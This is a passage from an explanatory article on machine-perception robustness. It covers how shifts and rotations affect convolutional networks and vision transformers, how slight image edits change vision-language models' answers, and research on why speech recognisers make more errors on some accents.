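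One new value can change which grid the method keeps. In the row 3, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, the odd places hold 3, 1, 1 and the even places hold 2, 3, 1. Their sums of squares are 11 and 14, so the method keeps 2, 3, 1. If the row moves one place to the left and the first 3 reappears at the end, the sums are still 11 and 14, and the method still keeps 2, 3, 1. But if a 4 enters from outside the picture instead, the row becomes 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 4. The grid that lost the 3 now holds 1, 1, 4, with a sum of 18, so the method switches to it and the network receives 1, 1, 4 instead of 2, 3, 1.

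The border would matter even if the choice of grid never changed. Each layer mixes neighbouring values, so a difference at the edge spreads further into the picture. Chaman and Dokmanić measured how much stability this loses on CIFAR-10 by using ordinary zero padding and random crops instead of cyclic shifts. The stability of ResNet-18 with their method fell from 100% to 95.1%, compared with 90.8% for the standard network. Surrounding the picture with enough zeros would help, but it would take more memory and computation.

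### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is the same as a convolution whose filter is as wide as a patch and moves a whole patch at a time. The network therefore subsamples the image by a factor of 14 or 16 in its first step, with no blur to prevent aliasing.

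When the picture moves sideways by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so every token can change. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a row cut into patches of length L has L different sets of tokens, depending on where the cuts fall. A picture cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 sets, because the cuts can move both horizontally and vertically. Only a shift by a whole number of patches reproduces the same tokens, and even then their positions change. This matters because most vision transformers add a code for each token's position, since attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, ignores their order.

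The position code can leave strong traces in the final features. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) used a linear formula to predict each patch's coordinates from its features. They tested it on microscope images of uniform materials, where the content gives no clue to position. The formula explained 86% of the variation in position for DINOv2 and 97% for DINOv3, two widely used models that learned from unlabelled images, but only 12% for CLIP and 7% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. All four models cut images into patches, so the strength of this position bias depends heavily on training.

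To remove it, they replaced the position code with a penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens, and briefly retrained the model. The formula could no longer predict position, and accuracy stayed about the same on standard tests that involve labelling every pixel. However, memory use rose from 240 to 765 megabytes for an image 1,500 pixels wide, and the altered DINOv2 was worse at recognising large objects as wholes.

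The patch grid itself may have only a small effect on average accuracy. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran a DINOv3 model on street scenes with four positions of the grid, half a patch apart, and averaged the outputs. The score for labelling every pixel rose from 52.9 to 53.5, and the running time quadrupled. Averaging over four ordinary shifts raised the score to 53.2, so about half of the gain came from averaging in general.

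Vision transformers can be repaired in similar ways to convolutional networks. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues use the picture's content to choose the position of the patch grid, much as Chaman and Dokmanić choose a sampling grid, and get exact invariance to cyclic shifts. The invariance holds only for shifts of whole pixels, but a moving camera also shifts the picture by fractions of a pixel.

Michaeli and Soudry's Alias-Free ViT also handles shifts by a fraction of a pixel, at least approximately. It replaces the single cut into patches with several convolutions, each followed by a filter that removes detail too fine for the next sampling step. It applies the simple functions between layers at a higher resolution and filters the result before lowering the resolution again. Its attention compares features instead of positions, by multiplying two features' maps position by position and adding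 up the products. A shift moves both maps together, so the total stays the same.

The table compares three versions of the XCiT-Small transformer on ImageNet with cyclic shifts. Worst-case accuracy covers all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction.

| Version | Accuracy | Same label after whole-pixel shift | Same label after half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
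|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version took seven times as long to train as the standard one, mainly because of the repeated filtering. It had higher worst-case accuracy under realistic shifts than the other transformers in the test, but no guarantee applies to those shifts.

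### Large models and realistic shifts

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether very large training sets had stopped one-pixel shifts from changing a model's answer. They scaled 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 pixels, cut a 224-pixel window from each and then moved the window by one pixel. The whole object was visible in every possible window. The models included DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images.

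Shifman and Weiss recorded changes in both the label and the representation. To test the representation, they used the features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and counted a failure if any one-pixel shift led to a different picture. The table also includes AFC, a convolutional network built to be exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, and DINOv2 with their repair.

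| Model | Most similar picture changes (worst shift) | Label changes (worst shift) | Label changes (random shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 14% | 5.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 43% | 15% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 38% | 7% | 2.4% |
| AFC | 10% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

By this measure, the representation changed significantly for about 40% of images in the two large models. The measure is strict because several of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar, so a tiny change in the features can reorder them. A user who needs only the label would see far fewer errors. But many developers build other systems on these models' features, and an image search returns a different result when the nearest picture changes. AFC failed on about one image in ten (11% in the paper's abstract), even though its answers never change under cyclic shifts.

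The repair, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every window of 140 by 140 pixels in the picture, and the classifier receives only the highest-scoring one. After a shift of one pixel, nearly all the same windows are still in the picture, so the same one usually scores highest and the classifier gets exactly the same input. A filter made of random numbers worked about as well as one designed to pick out regions of interest, so the formula doesn't have to find the object.

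For a picture n pixels wide, a window k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, Shifman and Weiss prove that an attacker succeeds with probability at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

The proof assumes that the best window is equally likely to be anywhere. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a window of 140 pixels and shifts of up to one pixel, the bound is 1 − (83/87)², or about 9%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, it rises to 58%. A smaller window reduces the bound because more windows fit inside the picture, but it shows the classifier less of the scene. With windows of 140 pixels, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts.

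### Building in rotation

Rotation needs a different remedy, because ordinary convolution isn't equivariant to it even without subsampling. A filter that responds to vertical edges responds weakly after a 90-degree rotation makes those edges horizontal. A network can learn separate filters for each orientation, but only from examples.

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, build the orientations in. An ordinary convolution compares the picture f with a filter ψ at every position x. Their version compares the picture with the filter at every position and in every orientation. If g stands for one such combination of a rotation and a shift, the output is

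[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σᵧ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y)

where the sum runs over all pixels y. With four orientations, every filter produces four maps. When the picture turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and the four maps trade places in a fixed cycle. Later layers treat the four maps as a unit and turn their own filters in the same way, so the pattern holds throughout the network. A final step that averages over the orientations, or takes their maximum, makes the label invariant.

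Cohen and Welling keep the orientations separate until the end because a network with invariant features in its middle layers can't detect whether the parts of an object fit together. It would detect two eyes and a mouth but not whether the mouth was the right way up relative to the eyes. Their network had an error rate of 2.28% on a rotated version of MNIST, the best result at the time.

The guarantee is exact for turns of 90 degrees, which map the pixel grid onto itself, and a version with eight maps also covers mirror images. The guarantee doesn't extend to the tilts of a few degrees that misled the classifiers tested by Engstrom and colleagues. Using finer rotation steps helps only partly. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) describes a network with eight orientations as exactly equivariant at multiples of 45 degrees and only approximately equivariant in between. Even at 45 degrees,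 rotating a real picture requires interpolating between pixels.

Rotating the small filters takes little computation, but computing and storing the resulting maps takes more. According to *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), the maps come in groups of four, or eight with mirror images. A layer with the same number of independent filters therefore has four or eight times as many maps. If the designer keeps the number of maps fixed instead, the network has fewer independent filters.

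The alternative is to turn the input to a standard pose first and then use any classifier, as Singhal and colleagues did by choosing the most typical of eight rotated versions. If the program picks the same version however the picture was rotated, the classifier's answer can't change. Crop selection works the same way for shifts. But a program that tries angles 45 degrees apart can't fully straighten a picture tilted by 20 degrees, and a photograph that has lost its corners no longer yields exactly the same versions. Scoring every version also takes extra computation.

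### When the symmetry is wrong

Both methods fail if the right answer depends on the pose. A digit reader that is invariant to half turns can't tell a 6 from a 9. Turning every digit to a standard pose has the same effect, because the 6 and the 9 end up as the same picture.

Exact invariance to even small rotations causes the same problem. Suppose that a classifier never changes its answer when any picture turns by 30 degrees. Six such turns make a half turn, so it must give the 6 and the 9 the same label. A classifier that distinguishes them must therefore change its answer somewhere between the two. It can be reliable for digits tilted as people normally write them, but it can't be exactly invariant for every input. One solution is to keep the network equivariant but leave out the final averaging over orientations, so that the last step can still use the digit's orientation.

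Rotation symmetry suits pathology well because tissue under a microscope has no natural top, but the orientation of an ordinary photograph helps to identify what it shows. Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteed invariance for every input may lower accuracy on collections in which photographers place objects in similar ways. For shifts, this loss has mostly not appeared so far. Blurring and adaptive sampling raised the accuracy of convolutional networks, although adaptive sampling slightly lowered XCiT-Small's. Methods for rotation can reduce accuracy more, as Singhal and colleagues' method did on upright photographs. Position can also be informative, and Pawlowsky and colleagues give layered materials as a case in which a model should keep it.

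## Do vision-language models keep their answers when an image changes slightly?

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, usually keep their answers when an image changes slightly, but even strong ones sometimes don't. Jung, Jeong and colleagues found in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) that small changes in brightness altered GPT-5.5's answer on 9.6% of a set of physics questions and Claude Opus 4.8's on 21.7%. The answer for each picture had 15 chances to change, so any single brightness change probably alters answers less often than that.

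Most vision-language models have two parts. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into features. A language model then takes in the features and the question and writes the answer one token at a time. A slight change to the picture can shift the features, and a small shift can lead the language model to write a different answer.

### Image features under common edits

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far the features move. They tested six encoders from the CLIP and DINOv2 families on nine of the corruption types in ImageNet-C, including JPEG compression, brightness changes and several kinds of blur, but not rotation. Each encoder f turns a picture x into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point at distance 1 from the origin. If P(x, k) is the picture after an edit of strength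 k, their main measure is the smallest r for which some centre c satisfies

‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖₂ ≤ r for every strength k

This is the radius of the smallest ball that holds the embeddings of all versions of the picture, including the original. It is 0 if the edit never moves the embedding, and it can't exceed 1.

Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 training was consistently more robust. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.084 for a large CLIP transformer and 0.038 for the DINOv2 model of the same size, but under defocus blur it was 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2. Larger models were more stable in the DINOv2 family but mostly less stable in the CLIP family.

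Classification accuracy fell roughly in line with the radius. The CLIP transformer's average accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 65.1% under JPEG compression and to 59.0% under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. The largest DINOv2 model's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.6% under compression and to 82.9% under blur. These figures are averages over several strengths of each distortion, so they don't show how many images failed at the strongest. Both model families date from 2023 or earlier, and newer encoders may do better.

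Liu and colleagues reduced the movement with further training. They trained the encoder to give edited and unedited pictures similar embeddings, and to keep the embeddings of unedited pictures close to their original values. This made the CLIP transformer more stable under JPEG compression and left its accuracy on unedited pictures almost unchanged.

### Answers that flip

Jung and colleagues tested complete models on physics questions that come with a diagram or a scene and need several steps of reasoning. They made each picture lighter or darker by about half a photographic stop, which multiplies or divides the light by roughly 1.4 to 1.6. They counted a flip when the model's answer differed from the one it gave for the original picture.

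| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The appendix specifies 15 random brightness changes per picture. The flip rate appears to be the share of pictures for which at least one of the 15 changed the answer, because GPT-5.5's 9.6% rate corresponds to 41 flips out of about 427 pictures. If so, a single change altered GPT-5.5's answer between 0.6% of the time (if the answer changed only once per affected picture) and 9.6% of the time (if it changed all 15 times). For Claude Opus 4.8, the range is 1.4% to 21.7%.

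Some of these flips may be random rather than caused by the changes to the pictures. Commercial models can give different answers to exactly the same input, and Jung and colleagues report no repeated runs on unaltered pictures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. If a model's answer varied at random in only 1% of runs, about 14% of pictures would show at least one flip in 15 runs. Random variation doesn't explain the flips in the two open models, Qwen and Gemma, because the researchers ran them without randomness. When they repeated one complete experiment, all 1,040 outputs were the same.

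The models tended to flip on the same questions. Of GPT-5.5's 41 flips, 31 were on pictures where Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped, compared with about 20 expected by chance. But this doesn't rule out random variation, since a model that gives two answers nearly equal probability is likely to flip whether or not the picture changes.

A flip can also correct a wrong answer. But the two open models were right on only about 30% of the altered pictures that caused flips, so flips seem to do harm more often than good.

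When a model writes out its reasoning, the text shows where a slight image change starts to affect the answer. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B received two nearly identical pictures of a robot and produced the same text until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, then predicted different actions. Jung and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens at each step. Where the outputs for the original and altered pictures diverged, the gap was below 0.3 in 93% of cases, compared with 12% at other steps. Slight image changes therefore mostly alter the output where the two likeliest tokens have similar probabilities.

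They used this to design a repair. For pictures that caused flips, they recorded how the activations in one layer (the numbers that the layer computes) differed from those for the originals, and found the eight directions that captured most of the difference. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the repair changes the layer's activations h to

h′ = h − αUUᵀh

where α sets how strongly to damp them. It does this only once the gap between the two likeliest tokens is small. For Qwen3-VL-8B under brightness changes, the repair restored the original answer on 64.5% of the pictures that had flipped, but it also changed about one in eight answers that had been stable. It needs access to the model's internals and separate preparation for each kind of change, so a user of GPT-5.5 couldn't apply it.

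Small rotations of medical images often changed the open models' answers. Jung and colleagues rotated scans and other images by 1.5 to 4 degrees, again with repeated tries per image. Qwen3-VL-8B's answer changed on 57.3% of the images and Gemma-3-12B's on 63.0%. Lens smudges on pictures of robots at work changed the answer less often, on 15.4% of the images for Qwen and 27.0% for Gemma.

### Recognising, naming and predicting a rotation

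Recognising what a rotated picture shows, naming the rotation, and predicting what a picture would show after a rotation are different tasks, and a model that fails at one may still succeed at another. A model whose features were fully invariant to rotation could recognise a dog at any angle but couldn't name the angle. A model that confuses clockwise with counter-clockwise may still recognise the dog. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised nearly all the objects in unusual poses, but this doesn't show that it could have described the poses.

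In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell how far a photograph has been rotated. They selected 350 photographs, cropped them to squares so that the frame's shape gave no clue, and turned each one counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The model had to choose among the four angles. Three people did the same task on 50 of the photographs, mostly ones with subtle cues. The table gives the accuracy on those 50. Random guessing would score 25%.

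| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The researchers discarded photographs that at least two of the three people got wrong. This favours the human scores, but it removed only two photographs. The near-perfect scores on upright pictures are weak evidence that the models can recognise orientation, because a model that answers "0 degrees" whenever it is unsure gets every upright picture right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 95% of upright pictures but only 3% of upside-down ones.

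GPT-4o's errors came largely from confusing left with right. When Niu and colleagues showed it only sideways pictures and asked which way they had been turned, it answered "counter-clockwise" more than 80% of the time, regardless of the correct answer. The wording of angles may be part of the problem. In one explanation, GPT-4o accepted 90 degrees counter-clockwise but rejected 270 degrees clockwise, although both describe the same rotation. GPT-5 was considerably better at telling the two directions apart, but when given four options, it often mistook sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones.

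When Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the task with 1,000 other photographs, its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%. At 90 and 270 degrees, its accuracy fluctuated during training, improving at one angle as it got worse at the other. They trained only this small model, on a modest number of pictures, so larger models may still be able to learn to tell these two angles apart.

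A voting method made GPT-4o much better at identifying how far a picture had been rotated, without any training. The method rotates the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model for the angle of each version, subtracts the added rotation from each answer and takes the most common result. One of the four versions is always upright and another is upside down, and GPT-4o usually identifies those two correctly. With voting, its accuracy was between 80% and 88% at all four original angles. The method needs four times as many queries and works only when the possible angles are known in advance.

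### How far has the object turned?

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, studied objects that turn in front of a fixed camera. Their test, OR-Bench, uses photographs of 73 products on a turntable. The products turn about a vertical axis, which differs from rotating a photograph in its frame.

Twelve models answered increasingly precise questions about two views of the same object. The table compares people with GPT-5.4, the best model overall, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the best open model.

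| Question | Guessing | People | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the object turn? | 50% | 100% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 88.9% | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Which of nine angles was it? | 11.1% | 56.5% | 34.6% | 24.7% |

People also found exact angles hard, but their errors were usually small, such as answering 30 degrees for 45. The models mostly answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees. For three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these angles made up 91.8% to 99.6% of multiple-choice answers and 97.1% to 100% of answers given without options. They were correct in only a third of cases. GPT-5.4 gave them less often, in 68.9% of its answers.

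This habit seems to come mainly from language. When Wang and colleagues asked the question without the pictures, each of the three open models still answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 97.5% of the time. The pictures raised accuracy from 11.1% to between 22.2% and 24.7%, but almost entirely because the models recognised when an object had not turned.

The features contain more information about the angle than the answers do. To show this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, on the features from which the model produces its answer. They tested it on objects that it had not met in training. With B as the average accuracy across C classes, they scored both the probe and the model's own answers as

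100 × (B − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

which makes guessing 0 and perfect performance 100. For small, medium and large turns, the probe scored between 15.4 and 31.5 on the three models, 17 to 19 points above the models' own answers. In ordinary terms it was right about 44% to 54% of the time, still far below people. For exact angles it beat the models by at most 1.4 points, so the fine detail was largely missing from the features or at least out of a linear probe's reach.

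The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on the same kind of images and labels as those in the test. When Wang and colleagues trained it on a different dataset, it still beat all three models on small, medium and large rotations, but its smallest lead was only 3.7 points, over Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

They then trained a small decoder on other collections to estimate from the encoder's features whether the turn was small, medium or large, and added this estimate to the question as text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on that question from 40.7% to 66.7% and its average over all eight tasks in the test from 46.8% to 58.0%, above GPT-5.4's 54.4%. Training the language model itself on similar data raised the average only to 51.2% and lowered scores on other spatial tests by 4.5 to 8 points.

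### Predicting rotated text

To predict the result of a rotation, a model has to work out a picture that it hasn't received. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* with 342 short strings made from the characters b, d, p, q, 6 and 9. Rotating a string by 180 degrees swaps b with q, d with p and 6 with 9. It also reverses the order of the characters, so "6b" becomes "q9".

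Nine small open models received a picture of each string and had to predict how the string would read after a half turn. The best, MiniCPM-V-4.5, was right 6.14% of the time. Yet when shown the strings themselves, it correctly read 95% of the originals and 96% of the rotated versions, and six of the other models read at least 89% of both. The rotated strings look like ordinary upright text (a rotated "6b" looks like "q9"), so these reading scores don't show that the models can read upside-down text.

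The failure isn't mainly one of vision, either. When Wang and colleagues typed the strings into the question instead of showing a picture, six models predicted only 0.58% to 3.22% correctly, even though four of them could copy every string without error. Explaining the rule didn't help. No model exceeded 3.22% when given the picture and a prompt that described both the reversal and the change of characters. Several answered "b6" for "6b", reversing the order without turning the characters.

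The researchers also looked inside one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B. While the model was predicting a rotation, its internal state was most similar to the one it had when reading the rotated picture with a prompt that mentioned the rotation. In the last layers, however, the original string scored higher than the rotated one. The researchers suggest that the model partly represents the right answer and then loses it. The evidence for this is weak, because both situations include a picture and have similar prompts, which could make the states alike even if the model had computed nothing about the rotation.

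### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Users need to know whether a model will answer an easy question correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues' families of four related prompts measure this more broadly than the rotation tests do. The five best models got nearly every prompt right on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family, but they succeeded every time in only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. Across all 18 models, the share of families with at least one success was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share in which the model succeeded every time. A benchmark that counts one success in several tries as a pass would hide most of these errors.

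Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on such questions than on questions about text and symbols.

These figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd to a person. The prompts in a family can differ by more than a slight edit to a picture, so a model that gets one wrong hasn't necessarily changed its answer to the same question.

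Newer models still make many perceptual errors on questions chosen to be hard for them. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, and removed those that models already answered reliably. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra, gave at least one right answer in three tries on 65.6% of the questions. It scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart but only 27.5% on counting.

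## Why do speech recognisers fail on some accents?

Speech recognisers fail on some accents mainly because those accents are rare in the recordings the recognisers are trained on. When a speaker's vowel or consonant is closer to what a recogniser has learned for a different word, the recogniser often writes that word instead. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found that five commercial recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Grammar, recording quality and speaking style also affect the error rate, so accent alone may not explain a gap between two groups of speakers.

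### From sound wave to text

A recogniser typically receives sound as a waveform, a list of 16,000 air-pressure values per second. Most recognisers first turn the waveform into a spectrogram by cutting it into short overlapping slices, often 25 milliseconds long, and measuring the energy in each frequency band. A vowel shows up as a few strong bands, whose frequencies depend on the position of the tongue and lips. An "s" is a high-pitched hiss, and a "t" is a brief silence followed by a burst.

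An encoder, usually a transformer, turns the slices into features that also depend on the neighbouring slices. A decoder then turns the features into text. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compares three common designs, which differ most in this last step. OpenAI's Whisper outputs one token at a time, using the sound and the words it has already output. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 works directly on the waveform and outputs characters, with no language model unless a developer adds one. Kaldi, an older design, has separate parts: an acoustic model for the sounds, a pronunciation dictionary, and a language model that scores sequences of words.

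Kaldi's design makes the role of each part easiest to see. For a recording X, it looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

log P(X | W) + λ log P(W)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, the second measures how likely the words are regardless of the sound, and λ sets the weight of the second. Whisper combines the same two kinds of evidence in a single network.

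### How an accent leads to the wrong word

Some Americans pronounce "pen" like "pin", because the two vowels have merged before "n" and "m". Suppose one of them says "pen" to a recogniser whose acoustic model has learned mostly from speakers who keep the vowels apart, and the sound fits "pin" four times as well as "pen". After "she signed the letter with a", the language model might rate "pen" fifty times as likely as "pin". With λ = 1, this outweighs the acoustic score, so the recogniser writes "pen". In "write ___ today", neither word is more likely from the context, so the recogniser writes "pin" by mistake.

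Consonants cause similar errors. Many speakers drop the last consonant of "next" or "test", and Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, found that commercial recognisers sometimes wrote "neck" and "tess". Rhythm also affects recognition. Most American speakers shorten unstressed words such as "of" and "a", but people whose first language gives syllables more even lengths often carry that rhythm into English, which changes vowel lengths and can blur the boundaries between words.

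Recognisers that have learned a lot about likely text tend to turn unclear sounds into real words. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speaker of Nkore, a Ugandan language, who read "draw me a sheep". NVIDIA's recogniser Canary-Qwen wrote "turn me a say". Meta's MMS, which spells out characters, instead produced "wit dou a doubt" when a Vietnamese speaker read "without a doubt". Readers can easily spot such misspellings, but they may not notice a real word that is wrong.

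### The gap between Black and white speakers in 2020

Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They cut the interviews into short snippets and matched the two groups by age, gender and snippet length, which left 2,141 snippets from each. All five recognisers did much worse on Black speakers. Microsoft's was the best overall, with a word error rate of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the worst, at 45% and 23%.

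The gap between Black and white speakers is wider for unusable transcripts than for average error rates. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 41%, followed by Black women at 30%, white men at 21% and white women at 17%.

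Many of the Black speakers used African American English, a variety with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. A linguist counted its features per word in 150 snippets. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used 0.19 features per word, 31% in Washington, DC (0.088 per word), and 20% in Rochester, New York (0.047 per word). Rochester's rate was close to the 15% and 18% for the two groups of white speakers. The error rate therefore seems to depend on how people speak, and recognisers make far fewer errors on Black speakers who use few of these features.

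To find out which part of the recognisers was at fault, the researchers first checked vocabulary. Between 98% and 99% of the words that each group used were words that the recognisers could write. They then tested language models using perplexity, roughly the number of words that a model treats as reasonable continuations at each step. For a transcript of N words it is

exp(−(1 / (N − 1)) × Σᵢ₌₂ᴺ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

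The companies' own language models were not public, so the researchers used three public ones, including GPT-2. Its perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' transcripts and 55 for the white speakers', so it predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better, partly because they used fewer different words. But GPT-2 predicted particular grammatical forms poorly, such as "he a pastor", which had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

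The most direct test used 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age said the same phrase, such as "and then a lot of the". The five recognisers had an average WER of 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Since the words were the same, the difference must come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because they were trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

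This is strong evidence that pronunciation and rhythm alone can nearly double the error rate, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole gap. The gap was 10 points on the identical phrases and 16 on the full snippets, and phrases that both groups used are unlikely to contain grammar that differs between the groups. Regional accents may also have contributed, because the white speakers came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States.

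Newer recognisers had the same difficulty. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) repeated the matched comparison with recognisers built on four models first trained on unlabelled speech. These recognisers also made more errors on utterances with more dialect features. Their labelled training data was 100 hours of audiobooks, in which such features are rare.

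In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two recognisers that write speech sounds instead of words. Differences between groups of speakers remained, which might suggest the problem begins before the recogniser chooses any words. However, the correct answers came from a program that converts each transcript into its standard pronunciation, so a recogniser that correctly writes down a non-standard sound can lose marks for it. Saha and colleagues reduced this problem by also computing a score that forgives substitutions between similar sounds, but that score covers only some of the possible variation.

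### Accent and grammar

Mojarad and Tang measured the effects of pronunciation and grammar separately. They tested five freely available recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers of African American English. For pronunciation, they studied dropped final consonants, as in "tes'" for "test". For grammar, they studied sentences without "is" or "are", such as "they almost alike".

Among utterances where only the grammatical feature was possible, those without "is" or "are" had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than those with the verb. Dropped consonants raised the WER by at most 3.2 points, and in four of the five recognisers the effect was no longer significant when each utterance was counted only once. Dropping a consonant mainly affected recognition of the word it was dropped from. When the two features occurred together, their combined effect was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

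This result is compatible with that of Koenecke and colleagues, who blamed sound and not grammar, because a grammatical feature can cause more errors where it occurs and still contribute less to the overall gap if it is rare. The linguist in their 2020 study found an average of 3.5 pronunciation features per snippet and only 0.5 grammatical ones. The 2026 study also looked at just one of many pronunciation features.

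The size of the grammar effect is uncertain. If a speaker says "they almost alike" and the recogniser writes "they are almost alike", it has made one error in three words, a WER of 33%, although the meaning is intact. Sentences that leave out "is" may also contain more of the other dialect features, which the researchers did not label. The effect of dropped consonants may be larger than it appears, because errors in labelling usually make a real effect look smaller. A computer program decided whether each consonant was present, and it agreed with two human annotators only 64% and 41% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 60% of the time.

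### Recording quality and speaking style

Accent test sets differ in which of these influences they hold constant. In L2-ARCTIC, 24 people with six first languages read the same English sentences, and in the Speech Accent Archive everyone reads the same paragraph. This removes differences in grammar and vocabulary, but people speak more carefully when they read. The Black speakers' interviews in both studies above came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which has natural speech but recordings of uneven quality. For example, the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. This could partly explain Princeville's high error rate, but not the difference between Washington and Rochester, where the interviewers used digital recorders in the same year.

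Scott and colleagues held more of these influences constant. They used good recordings of 16 people from Washington State, four from each of four ethnic groups, who all read words in the phrase "write ___ today". Region, wording and grammar were therefore the same for everyone. The table shows the WER of four commercial recognisers they tested in 2022.

| Recogniser | African American | White | Mexican American | Yakama (Native American) |
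|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

White speakers had the lowest average, which supports the view that accent alone can cause a gap. But each group had only four speakers, so one person who is hard to transcribe can change a group's average considerably, and the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The choice of recogniser often mattered more than the speaker's group. Amazon's worst result, 13%, was better than any other recogniser's best.

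Scott and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to differences in vowels. For example, some speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, and some distinguish "cot" from "caught", which many Americans pronounce alike. Their counts provide little support for this explanation. Apple's recogniser made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers, and only 13 coincided with one of the three features for which the researchers give counts.

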